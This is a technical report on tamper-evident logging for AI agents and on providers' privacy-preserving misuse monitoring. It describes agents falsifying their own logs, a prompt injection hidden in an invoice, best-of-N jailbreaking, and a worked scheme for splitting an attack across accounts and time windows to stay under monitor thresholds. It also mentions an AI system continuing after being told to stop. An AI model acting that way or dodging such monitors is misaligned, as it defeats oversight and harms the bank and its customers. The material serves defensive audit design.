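a = H(r_1), b = H(r_2), c = H(r_3), d = H(r_4)

e = H(a || b), f = H(c || d)

root = H(e || f)

To prove that r_3 is in the log, the bank supplies r_3, d and e. The checker computes c, then f, then the root, and compares it with the root the bank published earlier. This is an *inclusion proof*, and it doesn't reveal the text of the other three records. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof:

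2^20 = 1,048,576 records

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The bank's agents take about 42 hours to produce that many spans.

A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the bank adds four more records, whose combined hash is g. The new root is H(root || g). A checker who kept the old root needs only g to recompute the new one, and a match shows that the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Other log sizes need a few more hashes.

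According to *Right to History* (2026), Crosby and Wallach (2009) showed that a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 KB of proof. The best-known use of this kind of log is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A site's owner can search these logs for wrongly issued certificates. The logs cover billions of certificates and many outsiders watch them, but nobody outside the bank watches its private log unless the bank arranges it.

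### Checkpoints and witnesses

The bank can arrange it by publishing *checkpoints*. Each checkpoint contains the number of records in the log, the root hash and the time, and the bank signs it digitally. The signature stops the bank from later denying the checkpoint, but the bank could still sign one for the genuine log and another for an edited version. It therefore has to send each checkpoint to a *witness*, an outside party that stores it. Before accepting a new checkpoint, the witness can demand a consistency proof from the last one, which it can check without seeing the records.

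Suppose the bank sends the witness a checkpoint every hour. The agent makes the payment at 10:04, and the next checkpoint goes out at 11:00. Until then, the bank can rewrite the payment record without contradicting anything the witness holds. Any later rewrite would contradict the 11:00 checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints leave at most about an hour of records, or 25,000 spans on average, open to undetected rewriting. If an employee invents an approval at 15:00 and dates it 10:03, they can only place it after the records that earlier checkpoints cover, and its position shows that it was backdated.

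Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ways to detect forked logs, in which one history splits into two versions that are each internally valid. Hash chains and Merkle trees alone detected none of the ten forks, but comparison with published checkpoints detected all ten.

They published their checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. They measured how much computation each checkpoint used on a test network. At the prices they assumed, a checkpoint would cost about 0.23 cents on a cheap secondary network and $6.89 on Ethereum's main one. The bank's 24 daily checkpoints would cost about 6 cents or $165 a day. They argue that with a blockchain, the parties to a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. A bank that already has a named auditor could use a timestamping service instead, which they accept may be cheaper and simpler. *Mandato* (2026)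 proposes timestamps from providers approved under EU law, because EU courts presume such timestamps to be sound.

The witness has to be independent of the bank. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own trust domain still requires trust in the operator. The witness should also raise an alarm when a checkpoint is late, since a delay gives the bank more time to rewrite the log. Checkpoints can't replace backups, because if the bank loses its records, the witness can show that a log existed but not what was in it.

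### Erasing text without breaking the log

The bank also has to delete personal data, even though nobody should be able to change the log. The usual solution is to put only a hash of the text in the chain and store the encrypted text separately. *aiAuthZ* (2026) clears the encrypted text of old records, leaves their hashes and decisions in place, and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies. An outsider can see that the bank erased something and when, but not whether it was following its retention policy or hiding a mistake.

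In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each record has its own encryption key, so the bank can give an auditor the keys to three records out of a thousand. But the software derives those keys from a single batch key and can derive them again at any time, so deleting a record's own key doesn't erase the record for good. To do that, the bank has to re-encrypt anything else in the batch that it needs to keep, then destroy the batch key.

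The hash can also leak information. British bank account numbers have eight digits, so there are only 100 million of them, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all within minutes to see which one matches. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it and destroying that value along with the text. But a customer who kept the invoice can then no longer prove that it matches the bank's record.

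The details that remain, such as times and tool names, can still identify people. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that such logs can retain sensitive content or linkable identifiers. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the metadata and the retention policy.

### Events that never reached the log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that none of these methods can show that a log is complete. At the bank, for example, the agent might make 40 payments in a day, all with approval, and log them all. Or it might make the same 40 payments and one more without approval, and log only the 40. The log, signatures and checkpoints would be identical in both cases, and they would all verify. A checker who sees only this evidence must reach the same verdict in both cases, and so can never safely confirm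 that every payment had approval.

Disproving the claim takes much less evidence. One genuine payment with no matching entry in a complete approvals log is enough.

*Mandato* says its log lets an auditor verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". That can be true only of decisions that passed through its enforcement software. If a payment bypassed that software, the log would look the same as if the payment had never happened.

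Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a hash chain to the coding agent aider and making the agent falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 records passed the chain's verification.

Logs can also have unintended gaps. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 records from one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made.

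Close reading doesn't reliably catch such changes. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to judge them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the clean ones. Panels of three people flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but also 42 per cent of the clean ones.

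A log is generally weaker evidence if the agent it describes can write to it. A fault or hidden instruction that makes the agent misbehave may also affect what it records, and sealing the log afterwards preserves any false entries.

### A second record

The best remedy is a second record that the agent can't write to. Dai and colleagues put one logger between the agent software and the model, and another on the computer where the agent ran programs and changed files. They compared the loggers' record with the agent's own. Entries that appeared only in the loggers' record had been omitted from the agent's, and entries that appeared only in the agent's had been fabricated or altered.

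The comparison exposed all 28 of aider's false records. In a stricter test, with a model from another company and rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 clean records. In a separate test on five record formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions fixed beforehand. That number fell to one only after the researchers had seen the records and added more exceptions. A bank will probably need to tune the comparison on its own data before the alarms are useful.

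The two loggers detect different kinds of false records. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the agent's record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The logger on the computer recorded that the test program had ended with an error, which revealed the change in all 11 cases where a test had failed. This gives the bank a reason to check the payment service's reply as well as what the agent told the model about it.

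The ledger protects the bank against a faulty agent, but if the bank also runs the ledger, it could edit both records. Dai and colleagues therefore fetched the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the stricter test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep the text of the calls, so the bank's copy of the text can't be independently checked this way.

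Where the recorder runs also affects what happens when it fails. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logger that runs inside the agent's own process and never lets a logging failure stop the agent. That suits debugging, but it means the agent can act without leaving a record. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) puts the recorder in a separate program, and its signing software has no function for signing the model's prose as fact. For payments, the bank could also have its gateway refuse any instruction it can't log first. A broken log would then stop payments, which the bank may prefer to making payments it can't account for.

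*aiAuthZ* also numbers its entries, so a gap between 39 and 41 shows that someone removed number 40. An event that never reached the recorder gets no number, so it leaves no gap. If the gateway sends these numbers with each payment instruction and the payment service logs them, the bank can look for numbers that appear only in the service's log.

### Receipts from the tool owner

A *receipt* is a signed statement that a particular call took place. How much it proves depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs each tool call with a key the model can't read. This catches a model that invents a tool result. But the bank controls both the software and the key, so it could produce a receipt for anything.

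In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) has the tool's owner sign instead. In his system, called Sello, the payment service would write a receipt with the result, the time and hashes of the input and output. It would encrypt the receipt so that only the bank could read it, then sign it and add it to a public log. The bank can't forge the service's signature. A label on the outside of each receipt lets an auditor who has the agent's access token count the receipts without reading them. If a thief steals the service's key, they can back-date receipts, so checkers then go by the time when the public log accepted each one.

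Receipts still don't prove that a record is complete. An agent leaves no receipt when it uses a service outside the scheme, and a public log could return some receipts and withhold others. Figuera also says that no services had adopted Sello in 2026 and that they have little reason to. Standards may eventually help. The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) working group is standardising signed statements and receipts for transparency logs, but Figuera found that none of the group's drafts covered agents' tool calls.

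### Checking the log against the bill

The bank doesn't have to wait for new standards, because its partners already count things in order to charge for them. A model provider bills by the token, so it needs usage totals even when it deletes all the text under zero data retention. Suppose the bank compares one hour of its payment agent's log with its partners' figures:

| 10:00 to 11:00 | Bank's log | Outside record | Difference |
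|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1,152,000 | 1,179,900 (model provider's usage report) | 27,900 |
| Payee checks | 40 | 40 (supplier's invoice) | 0 |
| Payments | 40 | 41 (payment service's statement) | 1 |

The log shows an average of 28,800 input tokens per payment (1,152,000 ÷ 40), so the missing tokens amount to roughly one run. Together with the extra payment, they suggest that the agent completed a run that the bank never logged. The supplier's figure suggests that this run skipped the payee check. The bank can identify the payment from the payment service's statement and then look for its approval.

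The bank shouldn't treat this as proof yet, because an engineer might have used the same API key for a test while a colleague made the payment by hand through the same account. Zhao and colleagues discuss a similar invented case, in which a mail gateway shows four emails and a valid signed log shows three. They don't decide whether the agent sent the fourth, because other people could have used its account. Giving each agent its own credentials would settle many such cases.

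The provider's token totals may differ from the bank's because the provider may count cached text separately, bill a failed call, or put a call that runs past 11:00 in the next hour. The bank should log the counts that the provider returns with each response instead of its own estimates. Comparing totals won't reveal changes that keep the token count the same, or actions that the software takes without calling the model.

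### Designs and tested systems

Many proposals for agent audit trails exist only on paper. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) describes itself as a vision proposal and a protocol blueprint. Zhao and colleagues' method for checking claims is also untested. The table covers proposals that have been developed further, and includes Li's for comparison. One of them, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), tested software that checks each action before it happens and keeps a tamper-evident record.

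| Work | What the researchers built | What they measured | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain, Merkle tree and blockchain checkpoints | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging | Mostly synthetic events, plus 38 real ones |
| Dai and colleagues | Ledger outside the agent software | 64 of 66 and 109 of 115 alterations found | Coding tasks of up to seven minutes |
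| Figuera | Receipts signed by the tool owner | 0.45 milliseconds and 467 bytes per receipt | A laptop and a mock public log |
| Nian and colleagues | Checks before each action, with tamper-evident records | 8.3 milliseconds of added delay (median) | A feasibility test |
| AlSayyad and colleagues | Logger inside the agent's process | No overhead figures, despite a claim of low overhead | Working software |
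| Li | A design only | Nothing | None |

Overhead is therefore a poor reason to leave a log unprotected. At the sizes Bindschaedler and colleagues report, full protection would add 240 bytes to each of the bank's 600,000 daily spans, or 144 MB a day. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the software was preparing a checkpoint, which it could do in the background.

The detection results are less certain. Dai and colleagues' work is the most convincing because they committed to rules in advance and gave them to an attacker. The attacker still found a gap by copying genuine sentences to places where they didn't belong. All 35 of these attempts passed. After the researchers changed one line of code, none of 50 new attempts did. No study in the table tested a payment system or a dispute between real companies.

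### Trusted hardware

Special hardware can reduce how much outsiders have to trust the bank's administrators. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that runs code and holds keys where the rest of the machine can't read them. The chip can sign an *attestation*, a statement that includes a hash of the code it loaded. If the bank publishes its gateway's code, an auditor can send the chip a fresh random number, get back an attestation that includes it, and compare the attested hash with the hash of the published code. A match shows that a genuine chip is running that code now. If the log's signing key never leaves the protected area, administrators can't use it to sign a different version of the log.

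The attestation doesn't show that the code is free of bugs, that the data it received was true, or that the agent's traffic went through it. The bank could run a second agent with other payment credentials and no gateway. The payment service could prevent this by accepting only instructions signed by the attested gateway. Every payment would then have to pass through code that logs it first, which is about as close as the bank can get to a complete record. Bindschaedler and colleagues see attestation as a way to make the recorder harder to bypass, but leave it for future work.

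An administrator might also restart the gateway from an old saved copy of the log, so the hardware needs a counter that can't go backwards, or the log needs an outside witness. *Right to History* cites earlier work in which trusted append-only memory added only about 4 per cent overhead, though in a different kind of system.

Self-hosting makes attestation less convincing, because the organisation under suspicion owns the machine. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from current Intel processors using equipment that costs less than $1,000. With such a key, a dishonest bank could forge the attestation. Running the gateway in a cloud company's data centre would keep the bank's staff away from the chip, but the bank would again depend on an outside company to keep its records.

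## Misuse monitoring by the model provider when the customer holds the data

Customers and auditors will occasionally ask to see parts of the bank's log, but the model provider wants to check for misuse every day. Under ordinary terms, the provider searches its own copy of the prompts and responses. Once the bank has the only copy, the provider must either give up some of this monitoring or find a way to check the text in the bank's storage. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a system for checking it there.

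### What a provider misses when it keeps nothing

Even under zero data retention, the provider can run a *classifier* (a program that sorts text into categories) on each request and block the dangerous ones.

Some data stays with the provider even under zero retention, according to OpenAI's API documentation. If a scan suggests that an image shows child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for its staff to review. To speed up repeated requests, it may also hold encrypted data derived from prompts on its processors for up to 24 hours. Some services are not eligible for zero retention, including OpenAI's interface for hosted agents, which keeps data until the customer deletes it. The bank could get zero retention for a payment agent that runs on its own software and calls OpenAI's model, but not for one that OpenAI hosts.

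The main weakness of checking requests one at a time is that some misuse is visible only across several requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. One refused prompt may be an innocent mistake, but five hundred similar ones in an hour are probably an attack. In an OpenAI example from The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, several conversations each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

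Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. A thief with the bank's API key can send requests that each look normal, and only a change in the pattern of use reveals the theft. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report. An operation against about 50 organisations used an AI agent that handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

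The agent itself can also be at fault. OpenAI mentions a system that carries on after someone tells it to stop. A checker can recognise this only if it sees the instruction and the later actions together.

These examples make a good case for keeping some memory of past requests, but they don't show how much is necessary. Neither company said in its announcement how many attacks it missed with single-request checks but caught with retained text. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic argued for storing data for a "meaningful period" without showing that the period had to be 30 days.

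### From the 30-day rule to customer storage

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, when the company designated Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "covered models", meaning models capable enough to need extra safeguards. Both share an underlying model, but Mythos is available only to approved partners, while Fable is generally available and has additional protections. Organisations with zero data retention had to accept 30 days of storage to use either model, even if they accessed it through a cloud company. Older models kept their existing terms.

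According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted in a company report that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also acknowledged a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. When a company lets a new outside party hold sensitive data, it may have to notify its customers and rewrite their contracts, as Anthropic later acknowledged. Some companies also work under rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. They already had staff trained and cleared to read these documents, and they objected to Anthropic's employees doing it instead.

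OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August and presented it as a way to keep offering zero retention. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored text into the customer's cloud account. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention for internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers and enforcement still applied, and that the company could withdraw the arrangement.

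This interim offer fits poorly with Anthropic's safety argument. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that effective detection requires stored data, yet it allowed some customers to use the models for nearly three months without any data being stored. Anthropic could reply that it chose those customers and still checked their requests one at a time. Commercial pressure probably contributed to the offer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

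EFS entered public beta on 23 November for eligible customers on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come. By then OpenAI had added PSP to its API documentation, which refers customers to a separate setup guide and a technical white paper. These may cover points that the main documentation leaves out.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

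Suppose the bank's payment agent calls Claude through the Messages API, Anthropic's standard interface for model requests. The usual classifiers check the request. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the platform then transfers the input and output to the bank's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. The bank has to keep these records for 30 days, encrypted under its own keys. According to The Stack, the customer can choose where to store the data but has to let Anthropic's systems monitor it.

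Automated software then searches the stored records for patterns. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs this software in "occasional 15-minute scans". This could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment.

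If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a *Safety Case*, a report that contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can fetch it from storage or through an API and load it into the system that collects the bank's other security alerts.

However, the bank may not be able to read its own archive. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the records can contain prompts, responses and the model's reasoning in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. With EFS, the bank would therefore hold the missing reasoning behind a disputed payment in its own storage without being able to see it. The bank still needs a separate, readable log to investigate the payment or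 run its own analysis.

This also makes it unclear how people are meant to investigate a flag. Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The team could match the identifiers to the bank's own log, or Anthropic might provide a way to open flagged records. The bank should find out which before it relies on the system, because a Safety Case that points to transcript 8841 is hardly useful to someone who can't open it.

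On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests made through the Messages API in a suitably configured environment. According to Exame, it doesn't automatically cover data that other features store, such as uploaded files, batch job results, and sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service.

Cost shouldn't deter the bank. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company charges for storing and reading the data. At the earlier estimate of 9 to 18 GB of text a day, 30 days of records would total 270 to 540 GB. Storage at $0.023 per gigabyte would cost about $6 to $12 a month, before charges for scans and key use.

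The bank has to check its settings, because Anthropic announced customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review in September as three separate options. If the bank turned on only customer storage, its records would be in its own account, but Anthropic's staff might still be able to review them.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI offers two versions of PSP. In the first, "ZDR with PSP", the customer keeps the text on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. If these systems identify a risk, they send OpenAI a *safety signal*, which contains the category and severity of the suspected activity but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can appeal by sharing the relevant text.

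In the second version, "Private Retention with PSP", OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Its documentation excludes this text from human review "unless required by applicable law". OpenAI's August preview described a similar option, in which only the customer controlled the keys and OpenAI's staff had no copy. The November documentation doesn't specify whose keys protect the logs. A customer should ask who holds them, because the legal exception suggests that OpenAI may have some way to open the logs.

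OpenAI can also move a customer from zero retention to Private Retention. It can make particular models ineligible for zero retention for specific customers after giving written notice. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can apply "Safety Retention", which allows its staff to read text that classifiers have flagged. The promise that nobody at OpenAI reads the text therefore applies only while OpenAI keeps the customer on terms that include it.

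| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | EFS | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the text? | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Who holds the keys? | The customer, if eligible and if it adds its own | The customer | The customer controls the storage; the documentation leaves key arrangements to the guide | The customer, in the August preview; not specified in November |
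| What analyses the text? | Automated systems | Automated systems, which the cloud company operates on Bedrock and Google's managed service | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
| How long does it stay? | 30 days, or longer if flagged or legally required | 30 days | Not specified in the main documentation | Not specified in the main documentation |
| What does the provider learn from a flag? | The category, and the text if approved staff review it | That there is an alert, plus some metadata | Category and severity | Category and severity |
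| Can the provider's staff read the text? | A small approved group, for example after a flag | No, with fully automated review | No, except images flagged as possible child abuse | No, with the same exception and where the law requires it |

The two companies originally seemed to disagree about who should learn of a problem. Under Anthropic's September announcement, flags went to the customer and Anthropic's staff didn't have to review them, whereas OpenAI would receive a narrow signal and decide whether to act. But Turow told Metz in November that Anthropic also gets an alert, though it can't open the related data. Both providers now learn that something has happened without seeing the text. They still differ mostly in what happens next. Abdullahi says the customer reviews the case and reports back, while OpenAI's preview says OpenAI decides from the signal whether enforcement is needed.

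### An attack split between four customers

Moving the text into separate stores makes it harder to notice an attack that involves several customers. Suppose an attacker needs twelve steps to prepare a break-in. The monitoring software gives each step a suspicion score of 0.2 and raises an alert when one customer's total reaches 1.0. If the attacker uses a single customer's account, the total is

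12 × 0.2 = 2.4

and the alert comes at the fifth step. If the attacker has stolen keys from four customers and takes three steps with each, every customer's total is

3 × 0.2 = 0.6

and nobody gets an alert. Adding the four totals would bring back the 2.4, but a system that sends a signal only at 1.0 has sent nothing to add. The provider would need to receive scores from below the threshold too, which means collecting more information about customers who have done nothing wrong.

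The provider would also need a reason to add those four totals together. Thousands of other customers might have a score of 0.6 that month, and adding them all up would be meaningless. The provider could perhaps group scores by target, if each customer's scanner sent its score with a coded form of the web address under attack. But the provider could code a list of likely addresses, look for a match, and learn that the bank's agent had contacted that address. Popular addresses would also collect high totals from harmless traffic.

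Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch all four accounts but would also produce more false alerts. If one in 200 of 10,000 innocent customers reached 0.6 in a month, the provider would get 50 false alerts along with the four real ones, and nothing would show that those four accounts were connected.

An attacker can also spread the steps over time. With a 30-day window, one step every eight days puts at most four steps in the window, for a total of 0.8, and the attack takes 88 days. With a seven-day window, one step every two days is slow enough to keep the same total, and the attack takes only 22 days. Anthropic's announcement describes a "rolling window" without giving its length. Text must be stored for 30 days, but each scan may cover a shorter period.

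Sampling could leave further gaps. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. If it sampled one request in ten and flagged none of the twelve steps, it would keep about one of them on average.

Real detectors probably do more than add up scores. A language model that reads three steps together may notice a plan that three low scores wouldn't reveal. It would still be difficult to combine evidence from different customers, and neither company's announcement makes clear whether its system does so. Anthropic says data must be correlated "across time and accounts", but one customer can have several accounts.

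The original 30-day rule also kept text in separate places, since text from customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service stayed in those companies' clouds. A provider that held all the text would have the best chance of connecting the four accounts, but many regulated customers couldn't accept that arrangement.

### When the customer is the problem

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer wants to stop the misuse. If a thief has the bank's API key, the bank's security team can cancel it and find out what the thief did. It can also check whether an employee who seemed to be planning an attack was running an authorised security test, which the provider would struggle to tell from the text alone.

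Alerting the customer works badly if the customer is the attacker. An alert would tell a criminal company that its activity had been detected, and the transcript identifiers could help it learn which prompts to change. The provider can limit this damage by checking who is eligible, and both companies restrict access to their systems. The provider can also act on its own alerts. Anthropic, for example, says it investigates patterns of violations and may take measures against an account.

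Without the text, the provider must make this decision with little evidence. If it suspends every account with a serious flag, a mistaken flag could stop the bank's payments. If it asks for the transcripts first, an honest customer may have to reveal the material it chose the system to protect. A refusal is weak evidence of misuse, since a law firm may have no right to share a client's documents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives beyond the option to appeal.

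A customer can also cause harm by not reading its alerts. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in a thousand of the bank's 10,000 daily runs. Checking those ten false alarms at 20 minutes each takes more than three hours a day. If real misuse turns up once every ten days, staff will close about 100 false alarms for each real one. Tired reviewers may start dismissing alerts without looking at them.

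The provider could notice that a case has stayed open for a week if the metadata it receives includes the case's status. It would have much more difficulty noticing that a customer had carelessly marked an alert as a false positive. Neither company's announcement gives customers a deadline for reviewing an alert or explains what happens if they miss it. A sensible contract would set a short deadline for the most serious categories and let the provider restrict the account if the customer misses it.

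Finally, because the customer controls the storage, it may be able to delete records before the next scan or withdraw the key the scanner needs. The provider should notice if a whole store becomes unreadable, and it could refuse further requests until access returns. A few missing records are easier to overlook. To find them, the provider could keep a text-free checkpoint of what its platform wrote and have the scanner compare the store with it. The checkpoint would also show whether a customer had altered a transcript before sharing it in an appeal. Neither announcement describes such a check.

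### What each side has to take on trust

Regulated customers have good reasons to prefer these systems to the original 30-day rule, because the text stays under rules that their examiners already know and their own cleared staff handle the alerts. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expects such designs to make AI easier to adopt in finance and healthcare, but says that compliance will depend on how the vendor implements them.

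The privacy objection is that an automated scanner still reads customers' prompts. Anthropic described EFS as giving customers "complete privacy", according to CX Today, but Anthropic still learns about alerts. An alert linking a named pharmaceutical company to biological weapons could damage that company even if the alert was wrong. Employees may not know that their prompts are scanned. Smaller customers also benefit less from the change, because the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS.

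Providers can answer that the alternative is to miss serious attacks. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research supports part of this argument in the CBINEWS article, saying that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something from earlier. A scanner wouldn't have to retain the full text, since it could delete the prompts and keep a running score. But if someone disputes the score, investigators have little to examine without the text.

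Gogia thinks the design is feasible and verification is the hard part. The bank can't easily confirm that the scanner looks only for serious misuse, or that nobody has added new categories since the contract was signed. He also warns that zero retention shifts investigation to the customer rather than removing the need for it, and that PSP is not a forensic record.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues for protected hardware and remote attestation, which he says can provide auditable guarantees that are stronger than policy alone. He lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates as open challenges.

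Updates are one reason this is hard. Attestation can prove which version of the scanner is running, but a new attack may require a new version within hours. The bank can insist on approving each update, which delays the protection, or accept updates automatically and trust whatever the provider sends. Publishing the scanner's code would let the bank inspect it, but would also help attackers evade the scanner. An independent reviewer with confidential access to the code might be the best compromise, although urgent updates would still have to go out before the review.

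OpenAI is also testing *private inference*, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its model processes them. According to Metz, the work was at an early "alpha" stage in November. With private inference, the misuse checks would have to run inside the same protected environment, so it would matter more who can inspect and update them.

### Performance data under the AI Act

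Some providers will have a legal reason to ask for customers' records. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Like the Act's log-keeping duties, this duty doesn't apply yet.

If the bank builds its own loan agent on Claude, the bank rather than Anthropic is probably the provider under the Act, and it already has most of the data it needs. But if the bank buys the agent from a software company and keeps all the logs itself, the software company has the duty under Article 72 without the data needed to fulfil it.

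Article 72 doesn't by itself give the software company a right to open the bank's logs. Article 26 helps a little, because it requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, inform the provider where relevant, and report serious incidents to it. A contract can cover the rest. For example, the bank could agree to send monthly figures on how many applications the agent rejected, how often employees overruled it, and how the results differed between groups of applicants. If the figures looked wrong, the software company could ask for selected cases with the names removed.

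EFS and PSP wouldn't supply this information. They screen for dangerous use, such as hacking, and a loan agent can treat applicants unfairly without producing any prompt they would flag.

### Models that no provider monitors

The bank could avoid the negotiation by downloading an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the numerical parameters that make it work. If the bank runs the model on its own machines, no prompt reaches the developer. The developer can't detect misuse, suspend the bank's access or recall copies that others have downloaded. Users can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals.

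An honest bank can do its own monitoring because it has all the text. It can run a classifier on each request and search for longer patterns without worrying about what the provider sees. But it doesn't know about attacks on other customers unless it buys or exchanges that information. If the same attacker used models at four self-hosting companies, no model provider would have even the four totals of 0.6.

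A dishonest user can turn monitoring off. Detecting misuse then depends on tool owners and compute providers, the parties Chan and colleagues rely on in such cases.

The availability of open-weight models weakens the case for very strict retention rules on hosted models. A determined attacker can switch to an open-weight model, and a regulated customer that can't accept the rules may do the same for innocent reasons. The provider can then no longer monitor that customer's agents. How much this matters depends on how much more capable the hosted model is. If it can carry out attacks that open-weight models can't, monitoring it still denies attackers a useful capability, but that advantage shrinks whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model.

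## Incident response when the evidence is divided

Suppose the account on the disputed invoice belongs to a thief, who hid an instruction in the document telling the agent to pay him. The bank has to find out what the agent did, prevent it from happening again and tell the people affected. Its own log holds only part of the evidence. The model provider, the supplier and the payment service hold the rest, and they may not yet know that anything went wrong.

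No well-documented case matches this situation. In the main incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models, so the developer held the model's text, the agent software's records and many of the tool logs. No customer holds all of these, so the incidents apply to customer deployments only by analogy, but they are still useful because the organisation that the agents broke into held the rest of the evidence. Two earlier intrusions into cloud services are closer in terms of who held the evidence, because customers' own logs mattered in both, although people rather than AI agents carried them out.

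| Incident | Who held which records | When each party learned |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023 | The US State Department had an audit log of its mailboxes; Microsoft had records for all its customers | Access began by 15 May; the department noticed on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Customers had logs of their Salesforce accounts; Salesloft had the logs of its own systems | Thefts ran from 8 to 18 August; Cloudflare, one of the victims, heard on 23 August |
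| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face had the logs of its servers; OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and messages | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | The government side would have the portal's access logs; OpenAI had the agent's records | Access on 18 June; OpenAI knew in August; it told the government on 10 September |
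| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | Anthropic had the test records; three outside organisations had the logs of their own systems | Events from April onwards; Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July |

### Detection

The bank would probably first hear of the theft from the genuine payee, who is still waiting for the money. The model provider might notice the hidden instruction, and the payment service might notice that several banks had paid the same new account. Each could detect the fraud alone, but would then have to work out whom to tell.

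In the Exchange Online case, intruders forged the credentials that Microsoft's email service relied on. The State Department, a customer, noticed them first because it had a log that recorded when someone opened individual messages. Microsoft sold that log only with its more expensive licences, so a customer on a cheaper plan could have missed the same intrusion. Only Microsoft could find the other victims, and it searched more widely after the department's call. The final count was 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report. Microsoft later gave more customers access to detailed logs and extended its standard retention period from 90 to 180 days.

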